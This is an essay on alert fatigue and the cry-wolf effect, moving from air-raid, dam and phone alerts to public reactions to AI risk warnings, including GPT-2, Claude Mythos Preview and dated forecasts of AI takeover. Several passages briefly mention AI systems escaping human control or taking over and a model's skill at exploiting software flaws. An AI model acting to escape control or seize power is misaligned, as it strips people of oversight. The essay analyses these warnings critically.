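After Russia invaded in February 2022, the Ukrainian government helped develop Air Alert, a phone app that sounds a loud alarm when an air-raid alert begins in the user's region and notifies them when it ends. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, measured how people responded to the alerts.

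The researchers matched anonymous location records from about 17 million phones and other devices, roughly 60% of those in the country, with 3,256 alerts between mid-March and the end of September 2022. For each alert, they measured how far devices moved in every minute from 10 minutes before it to 30 minutes after. Movement was steady before the alerts and rose sharply just after them. Civilians couldn't know exactly when an alert would come, so the rise was very probably a response to the alerts.

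The jump was much smaller in July to September than in the spring. Van Dijcke and colleagues tested four possible reasons:

| Possible reason for the decline | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People went down to basements instead of running to shelters | Did devices lose altitude after an alert? | They did in March and April, but hardly at all by the summer |
| People stayed indoors, with two walls between them and the street | Look only at devices away from home or already on the move | Nearly the same decline |
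| People learned that local alerts were often false | Compare areas with more and fewer recent false alarms | Nearly the same decline |
| People wore out | Compare areas that had spent more and less time under alert in the past 21 days | No difference at first, then a steeper decline with more time under alert |

The third row matters most for the cry-wolf claim because response fell about as much in places where recent alerts had been more accurate. The decline therefore doesn't look like a cry-wolf effect, and more accurate alerts might not have prevented it. But the test only compares areas above and below the median for accuracy, and the two groups may not have differed by much. People may also judge alerts by what happens on their own street, as some Americans seem to judge tornado warnings.

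Van Dijcke and colleagues then estimated how the decline affected casualties. In the early months, fewer people were killed or hurt during alerts that set off more movement. Assuming that movement caused the difference and that the relationship held later, they estimate that the alerts prevented between 1,269 and 1,617 casualties. They also estimate that people would have avoided 8% to 15% of the casualties that did occur if they had kept responding as they did at first.

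The paper puts the number of casualties prevented at 35% to 45% of the number that occurred. That is about 26% to 31% of the casualties expected without alerts.

These estimates are only as reliable as the early link between movement and casualties. People move least at night, when they are also asleep in apartment buildings. If being asleep there makes night attacks deadlier, the calculation overstates how much movement reduces casualties.

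### Tired of alerts, or used to the odds

People would also respond less if the danger had decreased. By the summer of 2022 the front had largely stopped moving, and Russian forces were losing ground in some regions, so comparing spring with summer can't show whether people responded less because they were tired of alarms or because they were safer.

Two findings suggest that the decline was not just a sensible reaction to less danger. Response also fell among people close to the front, and it fell most in the areas that had spent the most time under alert, which were presumably not the safest.

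Other findings suggest that people were still weighing the risk. People responded about 50% more strongly to alerts on days when the government also sent nationwide warnings based on highly credible intelligence, such as around Independence Day, than to similar alerts in the same period. Within a region, people 275 km farther from the front responded about half as strongly. Van Dijcke and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how vivid the danger felt, because they expect the chance of a bombing to vary little within a region. That assumption is doubtful in regions that contain part of the front.

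People may also have learned how small the risk was during any one alert. The estimates imply that if nobody had responded, there would have been about 5,200 casualties over 3,256 alerts, or 1.6 per alert. Suppose a typical alert covered a million people and lasted an hour, which is about the median length. If everyone sheltered each time, together they would spend about 600,000 hours in shelters, or roughly a 70-year lifetime, for each casualty they could hope to avoid.

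This is a crude average, and the result is very different near the front. But it means that someone in a quiet region who stopped going to the shelter by August wasn't necessarily exhausted or in denial. Van Dijcke and colleagues treat "alert fatigue" and "normalization to risk" as one explanation, and they can't use their data to distinguish people who stopped caring from people who learned the odds.

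### Ukraine and Israel since then

Later accounts from Ukraine, mostly journalism, describe the same trend. Frontliner's *Getting used to war* (2026) reports that more people now sleep through night attacks or put off going to the shelter "for a few more minutes". Reuters' *After narrow escape, air raid sirens spark panic for a Kyiv child* (2026) reports that some people rush to shelters while others ignore the sirens. According to Save the Children's *UKRAINE*, there were about 4,000 hours of alarms in four years, or nearly three hours a day, and almost nobody could obey them all and keep a job.

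Israelis have also lived with alerts for years, and they report responding much more often. The Israeli research institute Myers-JDC-Brookdale surveyed 1,000 people in late March 2026, during a military operation. In its report, *Preferences and Protective Spaces among the Israeli public during Operation “Roaring Lion”* (2026), 66% said they always went to a protected space when the siren sounded, and another 16% usually did. People probably overstate how often they take shelter, and a survey during an intense campaign can't show whether they would keep responding through months of alerts.

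Israel's smaller alarm zones may help. According to OSAC, a US government service that advises organizations on security abroad, Israel replaced its 255 alarm zones with 1,700 smaller ones in 2019, partly to prevent fatigue. The Jerusalem Post reported that this halved the number of sirens in the next round of fighting, when militants in Gaza fired more than 400 rockets in 50 hours. About 500,000 people in some 80 towns and villages heard no siren at all. The change spared them needless trips to the shelter, but this doesn't show that people took the remaining sirens more seriously.

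### A siren below a dam

Enemy activity usually set off the alerts in Ukraine, but the siren in Carnation, Washington, never sounded for a real emergency. The town of about 2,000 people lies downstream of a 200-foot dam that belongs to the city of Seattle and provides Carnation with no water. If the dam failed, a 30-foot wave could flood the town.

The first false alarm came on a Tuesday in July 2020, according to Nautilus. Residents knew to head for high ground if the siren sounded at any time other than its Wednesday noon test. A loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed. Traffic out of town soon backed up, and a jackknifed horse trailer blocked one of the roads. Collienne Becker couldn't get out, so she went home and waited in her driveway to die, until a passing driver told her about a Facebook post saying it was a false alarm.

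By the spring of 2024 there had been seven more false alarms, and the city declared a state of emergency after the sixth. When the siren sounds, Mayor Jim Ribail drives up to the evacuation site and waits for people to join him, but "nobody's coming up". Becker, a resident, no longer trusts the siren and would wait to check whether an alarm was real.

This is probably the clearest cry-wolf effect among these cases, but the evidence comes from a few interviews. Nobody counted evacuees, and some people may have left by other roads or learned within minutes that the alarm was false.

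Becker thinks waiting is probably the wrong decision, but it is easy to understand. If the dam had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any year and the siren went off by mistake twice a year, as it did in Carnation, only about one alarm in 20,000 would be real. Occasional equipment faults are tolerable when forecasting common events, but when a disaster is very rare, a few faults are enough to make nearly every alarm false. Residents also had up to an hour to escape, so checking for two minutes would use little of that time, though it could put them behind everyone else in the traffic.

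### Phone alerts that people switch off

A phone alert gives people another way to stop responding, because they can turn it off. Douvinet, Cain and Jaffrezic (2026), in *Désactiver les alertes d’urgence sans fil*, report that 64 countries could send emergency alerts to mobile phones by February 2026, up from two in 2011. They also collected counts of the alerts:

| Place | Period | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
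| United States | 2012–2025 | more than 96,000 |
| Brazil | 2018–2023 | more than 73,000 |
| European Union | 2023–2024 | 9,100 |
| Romania (included in the EU total) | 2023–2024 | 7,158 |
| France (included in the EU total) | 2023–2024 | 59 |

About 85% of Romania's alerts were about bears, so bears account for roughly two-thirds of all alerts in the European Union. These totals are a poor guide to how many alerts any one person receives, because each alert goes to a limited area. The United States, for example, issues about 20 alerts a day across a population of more than 300 million.

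Douvinet and colleagues found only one study that measured how many people opt out of alerts, a survey by the research organization RAND after a national test of the US alert system in 2023. Of its 80,171 respondents, 17% said they had turned alerts off. The share was below 5% in six states and 29.5% in Texas.

In written testimony to Congress titled *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, Sutton (2025) points out that Texas also issues the most AMBER Alerts, which ask the public to look for abducted children. Texas routinely sends them to the whole state, so a phone in El Paso may sound for a child missing hundreds of miles away. Sutton acknowledges that we don't know whether fatigue is why people opt out. The link between AMBER Alerts and opting out comes from comparing states, and Texans may differ in other ways.

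CBS News describes the Texas figure as the share of people who had turned off *at least one type* of alert, so it may include people who switched off only AMBER Alerts and still get tornado warnings. People who switch off every alert are worse off than a skeptical resident of Carnation, who can at least hear the siren and check.

People who complain about too many alerts are often objecting to irrelevant ones. In Saskatchewan, Canada, authorities had issued more than 100 tornado alerts by mid-July 2026, 93 of them by the end of June. paNOW's *Tornado alerts on the rise* (2026) reports that residents objected to repeated alerts for the same storm and to alerts for storms far away. Greg Johnson, a storm chaser, once got a message to take shelter underground while standing under blue skies about 80 kilometres from the storm. Canadian tornado warnings cover large forecast regions, whereas American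 ones outline the storm's likely path. Johnson says that "now nobody even pays attention", but this is only his impression.

Many alerts also make it hard for people to judge whether they are relevant. Sutton says a warning should name its source, the hazard, the place, the time and what to do. Only 8.5% of American phone alerts from 2012 to 2022 included all five. In *Opting Out* (Sutton and Wood, 2025), emergency managers and members of the public attributed warning fatigue to how often alerts came, how relevant they were and what they said. They described people becoming numb to alerts, complaining about them and turning them off.

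These answers can't show whether the number of alerts or their irrelevance does more damage, because the two usually rise together. Sending an alert to a whole state makes it irrelevant to most recipients and adds to everyone's total. If irrelevance is the main problem, officials can keep issuing alerts as readily as they do now but target them better. In June 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the networks that carry the alerts, proposed better targeting. Its *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026) would help phones block duplicates and end exceptions that often send alerts to the wrong places.

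In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians blamed their fatigue on alerts that were irrelevant to their role or came at the wrong moment, as well as on overload. Some said useless alerts tired them less because they had stopped relying on them, so a person who reports no fatigue can still be ignoring alerts.

### What speeds the decline and what slows it

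Five things seem to affect how quickly people stop responding: how often the alarm sounds, how burdensome it is to act, whether anything else confirms the danger, whether the error looks avoidable, and whether anyone explains it afterwards. In most real cases several of these change at once, so the evidence for each is suggestive at best.

Response declined more steeply in the Ukrainian areas that spent the most time under alert, which is the best evidence that frequency matters. Intensive care units are an extreme case, and *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* cites a children's hospital with 5,300 alarms a day, 95% of them false. Tornado warnings are much less frequent, and Lim and colleagues found no link between the number of warnings in a county and whether people acted. Perhaps frequency matters only when alarms become part of daily life.

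*Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts* (2025) used phone data to show that the first alerts in an emergency made people leave quickly, while later messages had less and less effect. This decline may not be a sign of fatigue, because the people most willing to leave had probably already gone.

**The effort of reaching shelter.** In the Israeli survey, 93% of people with a protected room in their apartment or on their floor always or usually went to it. Among groups that had to go farther or had no protected space, the figure ranged from 50% to 81%. People with a protected room nearby may also be richer or live in newer buildings, so distance may not explain the whole gap. Of the reasons people gave for sometimes staying put, around 60% concerned motivation or risk, such as tiredness or thinking a hit unlikely, and about a third concerned physical obstacles. These categories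 overlap, because a tired person may manage a walk across the hall but not four flights of stairs.

People respond to alarms again when they see that the danger is real. A resident of Odesa told the Kyiv Independent that in the days after a major attack, some people in the affected area shelter again when the siren sounds. A near miss that reassures people has the opposite effect, and the effect of an attack seems to fade in the same way.

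People can also doubt an alarm because a sign they expect is missing. On January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent phones a warning of an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to correct it. Nautilus reports that many people interviewed later had been suspicious because no air-raid sirens were sounding. Carnation's residents can't see whether the dam has failed, because it is 16 miles upstream.

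Careless mistakes plausibly damage trust more than honest ones. An accident in Israel partly tests this. In October 2024 the country's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert* (Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, 2026) surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards. After a year of near-daily missile alerts, most were still willing to follow earthquake alerts and tolerated false ones, but they tolerated false earthquake alerts less than false missile alerts.

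One explanation is that people forgive mistakes about an enemy's missiles more easily than confusion over their own army's explosion. It could also be that people tolerate more mistakes from a system with a record of success, whoever is to blame for them. Missile alerts had often proved right, while this was the country's first public earthquake alert.

Explaining a false alarm afterwards can tell people whether it is evidence against the system. The forecasters may have done nothing wrong if the storm weakened at the last minute, but if a worker pressed the wrong button, the next alarm could be another slip unless someone has changed the procedure. The research on car warning systems supports giving reasons, as does Mackie's briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, which adds that people react differently to one false alarm than to repeated ones.

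In practice, agencies often explain little about false alarms. After a technical error sent an earthquake alert to phones in Ridgecrest, California, a second message called the alert "cancelled" and said it "requires investigation" (Nolan, 2023, *CEHC Professor Examines Earthquake Post-Alert Messaging Following False Alarm*). Residents could not learn from either phrase what had gone wrong. The original alert was no clearer, and one person told the researchers, "I don't know how localized it was" (Insurance Journal, 2023).

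Ontario apologized unreservedly for a false alert about a nuclear plant in 2020, and Los Angeles County apologized in a detailed statement after sending false alerts during the 2025 wildfires, according to The Western Wheel. It isn't clear whether either apology made people more likely to act on the next alert. An agency could test this by sending a full explanation to half of the phones that got a false alert and only a cancellation to the rest, then comparing how the two groups respond to the next alert.

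Correcting a false alarm doesn't immediately calm everyone. Researchers who analyzed Twitter posts after the Hawaii alert found that some people's anxiety stayed high for at least two days, according to UCI News, although users had shared the official corrections 35,000 times. Some residents said they would be better prepared for the next alert, but at least one said he could never trust the agency again.

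In September 2023 the head of Seattle's water utility apologized to Carnation residents, saying "clearly we have failed", and the utility replaced the warning system the next month. Residents complained that the new siren was too quiet, so the utility upgraded it. The upgraded siren went off by mistake the following March.

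## AI risk warnings so far and how people reacted to what followed

It is much harder to tell whether an AI warning was a false alarm than whether a dam warning was. When Carnation's siren sounded, residents could find out within the hour that the dam was still standing. But most AI warnings give no date, and the people who issue them often change the outcome by holding back a model or adding safeguards. Only a handful of cases are well documented, the earliest from 2019.

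### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a passage of text in fairly convincing prose, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared from the full model, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing.

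GPT-2 was weak by today's standards. Even on popular subjects such as Brexit, only about half of its samples were reasonable, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model "an experiment", wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could build the same thing.

Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in steps and let selected researchers study the feared misuses. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version half the size. OpenAI cited that small difference when it released the full model in November. It said it had seen "no strong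 evidence of misuse so far" but couldn't be aware of all threats.

OpenAI's precautions probably don't explain the lack of misuse, because other people had already replicated the model. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (August 2019) described several successful replications, including one by Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate. If propagandists had wanted such a tool badly, OpenAI's refusal to release the full model wouldn't have stopped them for long. GPT-2 was probably too unreliable to be worth misusing on a large scale. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as text generators improved.

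From the start, some researchers called the warning a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt. Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed research on detecting fake text, because such models were the best available detectors. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

### Two appeals in 2023

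On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They raised most of the dangers as questions, such as whether we should automate away all the jobs or "risk loss of control of our civilization". The labs didn't pause, and they have since trained far more capable models.

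One of the sharpest replies was *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, in AI Snake Oil, a newsletter by skeptical computer scientists. They accused the signers of "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates the power of what it criticizes. They also argued that disinformation is easy to write but hard to spread. Models good enough to write it had been openly available for a while, and the scientists had seen no prominent uses of them for that purpose. The lack of such uses four years later also counts against OpenAI's 2019 warning. The harm they did see came from carelessness, as when the news site CNET used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41.

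The second appeal, on May 30, was a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. A philosopher and two computer scientists replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), arguing from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control the technology.

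Neither appeal can be scored as a hit or a false alarm, because the letter recommended a policy and the statement ranked a risk. Neither text predicted a catastrophe by now, although a critic can fairly point out that three and a half years have passed without one.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that it would give its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, perhaps to people who wouldn't use them safely, and warned that the fallout "could be severe". Anthropic's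 chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also listed as an author on OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement.

The protective action was to fix the flaws first. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but it hoped to offer models of the same class once it had better safeguards.

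Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. The software developer Simon Willison found the security risks credible and thought the delay "a reasonable trade-off". In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a skeptic who said it "smells overhyped" and complained that people couldn't evaluate the model for themselves. The British government's AI Security Institute was able to evaluate it, and in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* it reported a step up over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. But the institute couldn't determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems, Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT.

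On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. Fortune's report on the launch, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), included a photo caption stating that Anthropic had "initially deemed the model too dangerous to release". Someone who read only the caption could easily conclude that the April warning had been exaggerated.

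The details don't support that conclusion. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explained that separate AI systems watch for risky requests, such as those about hacking or biology, and pass them to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Only approved organizations got Mythos 5, the version without the hacking restrictions. Three days later, Anthropic suspended access to both models because the US government issued an export control directive. By October it was offering a successor, Mythos 5.1, to approved security professionals.

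Two days after the June launch, the research group Epoch AI published its review of the evidence, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It treated two skills separately:

- **Exploiting a known flaw.** Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them of this skill, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.
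- **Finding new flaws.** Here the gain was unclear. In 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a great deal of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false positives.

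Skeptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that no cyber catastrophe followed its launch. Epoch AI replied that some of those scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview, and that several tests were too easy to distinguish the two models. It concluded that the abilities "aren't just 'hype'" and that making them widely available would probably force software makers to patch flaws much faster.

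Some of the people who passed on the warning went back to check it. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours published an explainer video days after the announcement. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the nonprofit, later asked *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* and answered "50/50".

### What happened to software afterwards

By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking and patching them. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reported that by mid-November, more than 100,000 flaws had been publicly recorded that year. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

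That steady share can make the outcome look milder than it was, and a false alarm ratio can mislead in the same way. If 1.4% of 100,000 flaws are exploited, that makes 1,400, while the same share of the 2025 total, which was under 50,000, is fewer than 700. So attackers may have used about twice as many different flaws as the year before. The figures don't show how much damage the attacks did, and attackers may yet exploit more of the flaws recorded in 2026.

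Patching can't explain much of whatever calm there was. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reported on VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had a fix. Restricting access to the model may have helped more, since attackers couldn't use it freely.

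It may also be too early to count the April warning as a false alarm. In mid-November, Fortune ran a headline about an expert who warned of a "vulnpocalypse" after four major US systems broke in six days, though a headline isn't enough to establish that AI was responsible.

### Forecasts with a date

Warnings became more frequent in September 2026. According to ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), Amodei published a blog post about "serious" risks, and he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were among the industry leaders who called for slower development.

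That month Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He gave this as a personal estimate and judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). In November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. In *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia (2026) quoted him as seeing a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

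These two forecasts are more specific than the earlier warnings:

| Warning | Stated odds | Stated deadline | The harm depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | None | None | Someone releasing the full model |
| Pause letter (2023) | None | None | Labs racing ahead without shared safety rules |
| Extinction statement (2023) | None | None | Nothing stated |
| Mythos Preview (2026) | None | "Not be long" until such abilities spread | Attackers getting them before defenders fix the flaws |
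| Hubinger (2026) | Above 10% | A decade | Nothing reported |
| Christiano (2026) | "High risk" | Three years | Nothing reported |

We can check Christiano's forecast in November 2029 and Hubinger's in September 2036, but neither check will be conclusive. Hubinger's estimate of a little above 10% means that humanity will most likely survive the decade, so survival wouldn't refute it, and after an extinction nobody would be left to check it. Christiano's "high risk" may mean 25% to one listener and 80% to another, and if no takeover has happened by the end of 2029, that would be much stronger evidence against the second figure. People could also disagree about what counts as a takeover, while extinction would be unambiguous.

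### Hype, or early and conditional?

The most direct accusation of crying wolf is Jones (2026), *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, which the campaign group Pull the Plug published in October. Jones lists earlier alarms about lost jobs, imminent "unimaginable" risks and loss of control, and says that "None of that has come to pass". He thinks the warnings are a form of advertising, because a company that calls its product terrifying is also calling it powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, says the same about talk of extinction.

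Other critics attribute the warnings to demand for frightening stories or to poor judgment. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, blames the competition for attention, which rewards people for telling horror stories. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable.

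Jones's examples of failed predictions don't fully support his conclusion. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, Mark Zuckerberg said we would soon work and shop in the Metaverse, and Elon Musk promised a man on Mars. All three were promises of good things, so they don't show that the same people exaggerate dangers. They are a reason to doubt the dates that technology executives give, and perhaps to doubt a three-year deadline for an AI takeover.

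The advertising motive is plausible for a company about to sell the model it warns about. It is less plausible for Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose warning provoked Jones, because Coxon resigned from Anthropic over his fears. Jones's better objection is that Coxon gave little detail about how AI would wipe out humanity and no evidence that others could check.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains why AI companies sound suspicious whatever they say. If they warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics see the warnings as hypocrisy or marketing. But their staff work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on future models months ahead, so they are often warning about progress that nobody outside can see. A well-founded warning could therefore look like a false alarm for a while. For the same reason,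 the public can't tell it from a sales pitch when it is issued, whereas a resident under a tornado warning can at least look at the sky.

Of the cases so far, GPT-2 comes closest to a false alarm. The feared misuse had not appeared when OpenAI released the full model, and it was still not prominent in 2023. Anthropic may have overstated its claim about finding software flaws, but its claim about exploiting them has held up. As Jones says, nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, but most of the warnings he has in mind gave no date for one.

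Hedges may not protect the reputation of those who issue a warning, though, because they tend to disappear when other people repeat it. OpenAI wrote that it wasn't sure about its decision to withhold a model, but six months later MIT Technology Review described the model as "so good at generating fake news that the organization decided not to release it". Fortune's phrase "too dangerous to release" also leaves out Anthropic's plan to release such models later. If most people hear only the short version, they will judge the warning by that.

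### Polls and experiments

Jones also believes that the public is becoming more suspicious of these warnings, but he offers no figures. Polls don't show people losing interest in the danger. The press release for the extinction statement cited a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, the Pew Research Center (2025) found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Most of that rise came by summer 2023, and concern then held roughly steady for two years in which no AI catastrophe occurred.

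The rise in concern in Pew's surveys is weak evidence against a cry-wolf effect. Pew's question covers harms from job losses to bad customer service, and concern rose as millions of people began to use ChatGPT, so the open letters may have had little to do with it. New worries could also have hidden a loss of trust in the older warnings. Someone can also be very concerned about AI and still distrust the companies that warn about it.

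Signatures are a cruder measure. The pause letter has 31,810. Two and a half years after that letter, which did not bring about a pause, the same institute published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. That statement has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many. But signing takes a minute, and the signers presumably believed the warnings all along.

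Researchers have measured how a warning affects people when they first hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on extinction risk that included a two-sided conversation. Before the event, the median person put the risk from advanced AI, if it develops unimpeded, at 50%. Afterwards the median was 70%, and 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. Estimates moved more among people who knew less about the subject beforehand. The audience had chosen to attend, and the survey doesn't show how long the change lasted.

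Nobody seems to have tested whether people respond less to an AI warning after an earlier one has failed, or whether hedging the first one would help. The Harvard survey measured the effect of hearing a warning, and the polls measured general concern. The experiments with salted roads and simulated extreme weather, described earlier, come closer to testing this, but their participants saw the outcome after every decision, while people who heard OpenAI's warning in 2019 are still arguing about whether it was right.

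## When mild outcomes would cost AI warnings their credibility

Without a direct test on AI warnings, the best guide is the evidence from storms, sirens and laboratories. How well that evidence applies depends on whether AI warnings share the features that make the cry-wolf effect stronger or weaker.

We can grade each inference from storms to AI by the strength of its evidence. A *supported* inference rests on a mechanism that researchers have measured in people responding to warnings. A *plausible* one has some evidence, but that evidence is thin or has another good explanation. A *speculative* one rests on reasoning alone. Even a supported inference may fail for AI, because the people in those studies were deciding about tornadoes, hurricanes and icy roads.

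### How AI warnings differ from storm warnings

| Feature | Storm warnings | AI warnings | Cry-wolf effect for AI | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place and time | A mapped area, within minutes or days | Usually the whole world, often with no date | Less likely | Plausible |
| Checking the outcome | Quick, by an agreed rule | Slow and disputed | Less likely | Plausible |
| Frequency | About 13 tornado warnings in five years in a typical southeastern county | Several in one month in autumn 2026 | More likely, though only through fatigue | Speculative |
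| Cost of the action | Minutes in a basement, or days away from home | Little for most people, a great deal for AI companies | Less likely in the public, more likely in companies and governments | Speculative |
| Source | One public agency | Companies, researchers, campaigners and critics | More likely | Plausible |
| Suspected motive | Forecasters have nothing to sell | Some of those warning sell the product | More likely | Plausible |
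| Real disasters | About 1,400 tornadoes a year | No AI catastrophe so far | More likely as years pass | Plausible |

AI warnings have no date or agreed test, so it is hard to tell when one was false, and that should protect their credibility. The clearest cry-wolf effects came from experiments in which people saw the outcome after every decision. Residents who had to find out for themselves barely knew their county's false-alarm record.

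But listeners who get no deadline may supply their own. Some people in the southern states counted a tornado *watch* as a false alarm if they saw no sign of a tornado, and Jones did much the same with undated warnings about AI. When people can't agree on the outcome, they can also judge it by what they already believed. Someone who distrusts AI companies may call GPT-2 a false alarm, while someone who fears AI may call it an early warning.

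Frequent AI warnings could tire people even if none proved false. In Ukraine, response fell about as much where recent alerts had been accurate as where they had not. But the comparison is loose, because those alerts sent people to shelters at all hours, while most readers of a headline about extinction don't have to do anything.

The burden of acting matters more for AI, because the people who warn are often not the ones who would bear it. Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk, argues in *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* that if a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth putting up with as many as 99 false alarms to stop one attack. One reader replied that the neighbors may not weigh the two as the shepherd does. Suppose an attack is a hundred times as bad as the bother of an alarm for him, but only ten times as bad for them. He gains from shouting whenever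 a wolf is more than 1% likely, but they gain from running up the hill only when it is more than 10% likely. Between 1% and 10%, it is reasonable for him to shout but not for them to come. After enough of these warnings, they may stop coming even when a wolf is likely.

A researcher who thinks AI could end humanity might want companies to slow down even at a 1% risk. A company that would lose its lead, or a government that fears a rival country, might want much better evidence. The public pays little directly for precautions and is fairly willing to support them. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. If wasted expense drives the cry-wolf effect, the effect should appear first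 among executives and legislators.

Storm warnings also come from an agency that has one job and nothing to sell. Brennan (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as 'clever marketing trick'* that Irish experts questioned the evidence when Anthropic warned that advanced AI could escape human control. Serazio points out that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, at a time when both OpenAI and Anthropic are considering trillion-dollar stock market listings. A listener who suspects this has a reason to discount the next warning, even without thinking that anyone is lying. In the telephone survey after storms, about a third of people already thought of false alarms as baseless or dishonest.

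When many people speak about AI, one person's mistake can also damage the others' credibility. Jones held technology executives' failed promises against a researcher who had made none of them. This is unfair to the researcher, but people who can't tell the speakers apart may well do the same.

The absence of a real AI disaster may matter most in the long run. Tornadoes keep striking, and in the invented example of the newcomer and the forecast office, one correct warning restored more trust than five false alarms had destroyed. People who predict an AI catastrophe have had no comparable event to restore trust in them. Smaller harms and more capable models could restore some trust by reminding people why anyone was worried. That is speculative, and trust could instead fall if people see powerful models arrive year after year and come to no harm.

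### What a quiet year proves

Bayes' rule shows how much credibility a warning should lose when nothing happens. Suppose a listener gives even odds to a forecaster's estimate of the risk and to the view that the catastrophe won't happen. A quiet period is certain if there is no risk, but its probability is one minus the claimed risk if the forecaster is right. Each quiet period therefore multiplies the odds that the forecaster is right by one minus the claimed risk.

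A risk of 10% per decade, spread evenly, is about 1% a year. If the forecast is right, a quiet year has a probability of about 0.99, so one quiet year lowers a listener's belief in the forecast only from 50% to 49.7%. Belief falls much further if the forecast is 60% within three years and all three are quiet. That outcome has a probability of only 0.4 if the forecast is right, so the odds fall from 1:1 to 0.4:1, and belief drops to 0.4/1.4, or about 29%.

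| Claimed risk of catastrophe | Belief after one quiet year | Belief after three quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| "Some day", with no odds | 50% | 50% |
| 10% within a decade | 49.7% | 49.2% |
| 25% within three years | 47.6% | 42.9% |
| 60% within three years | 42.4% | 28.6% |
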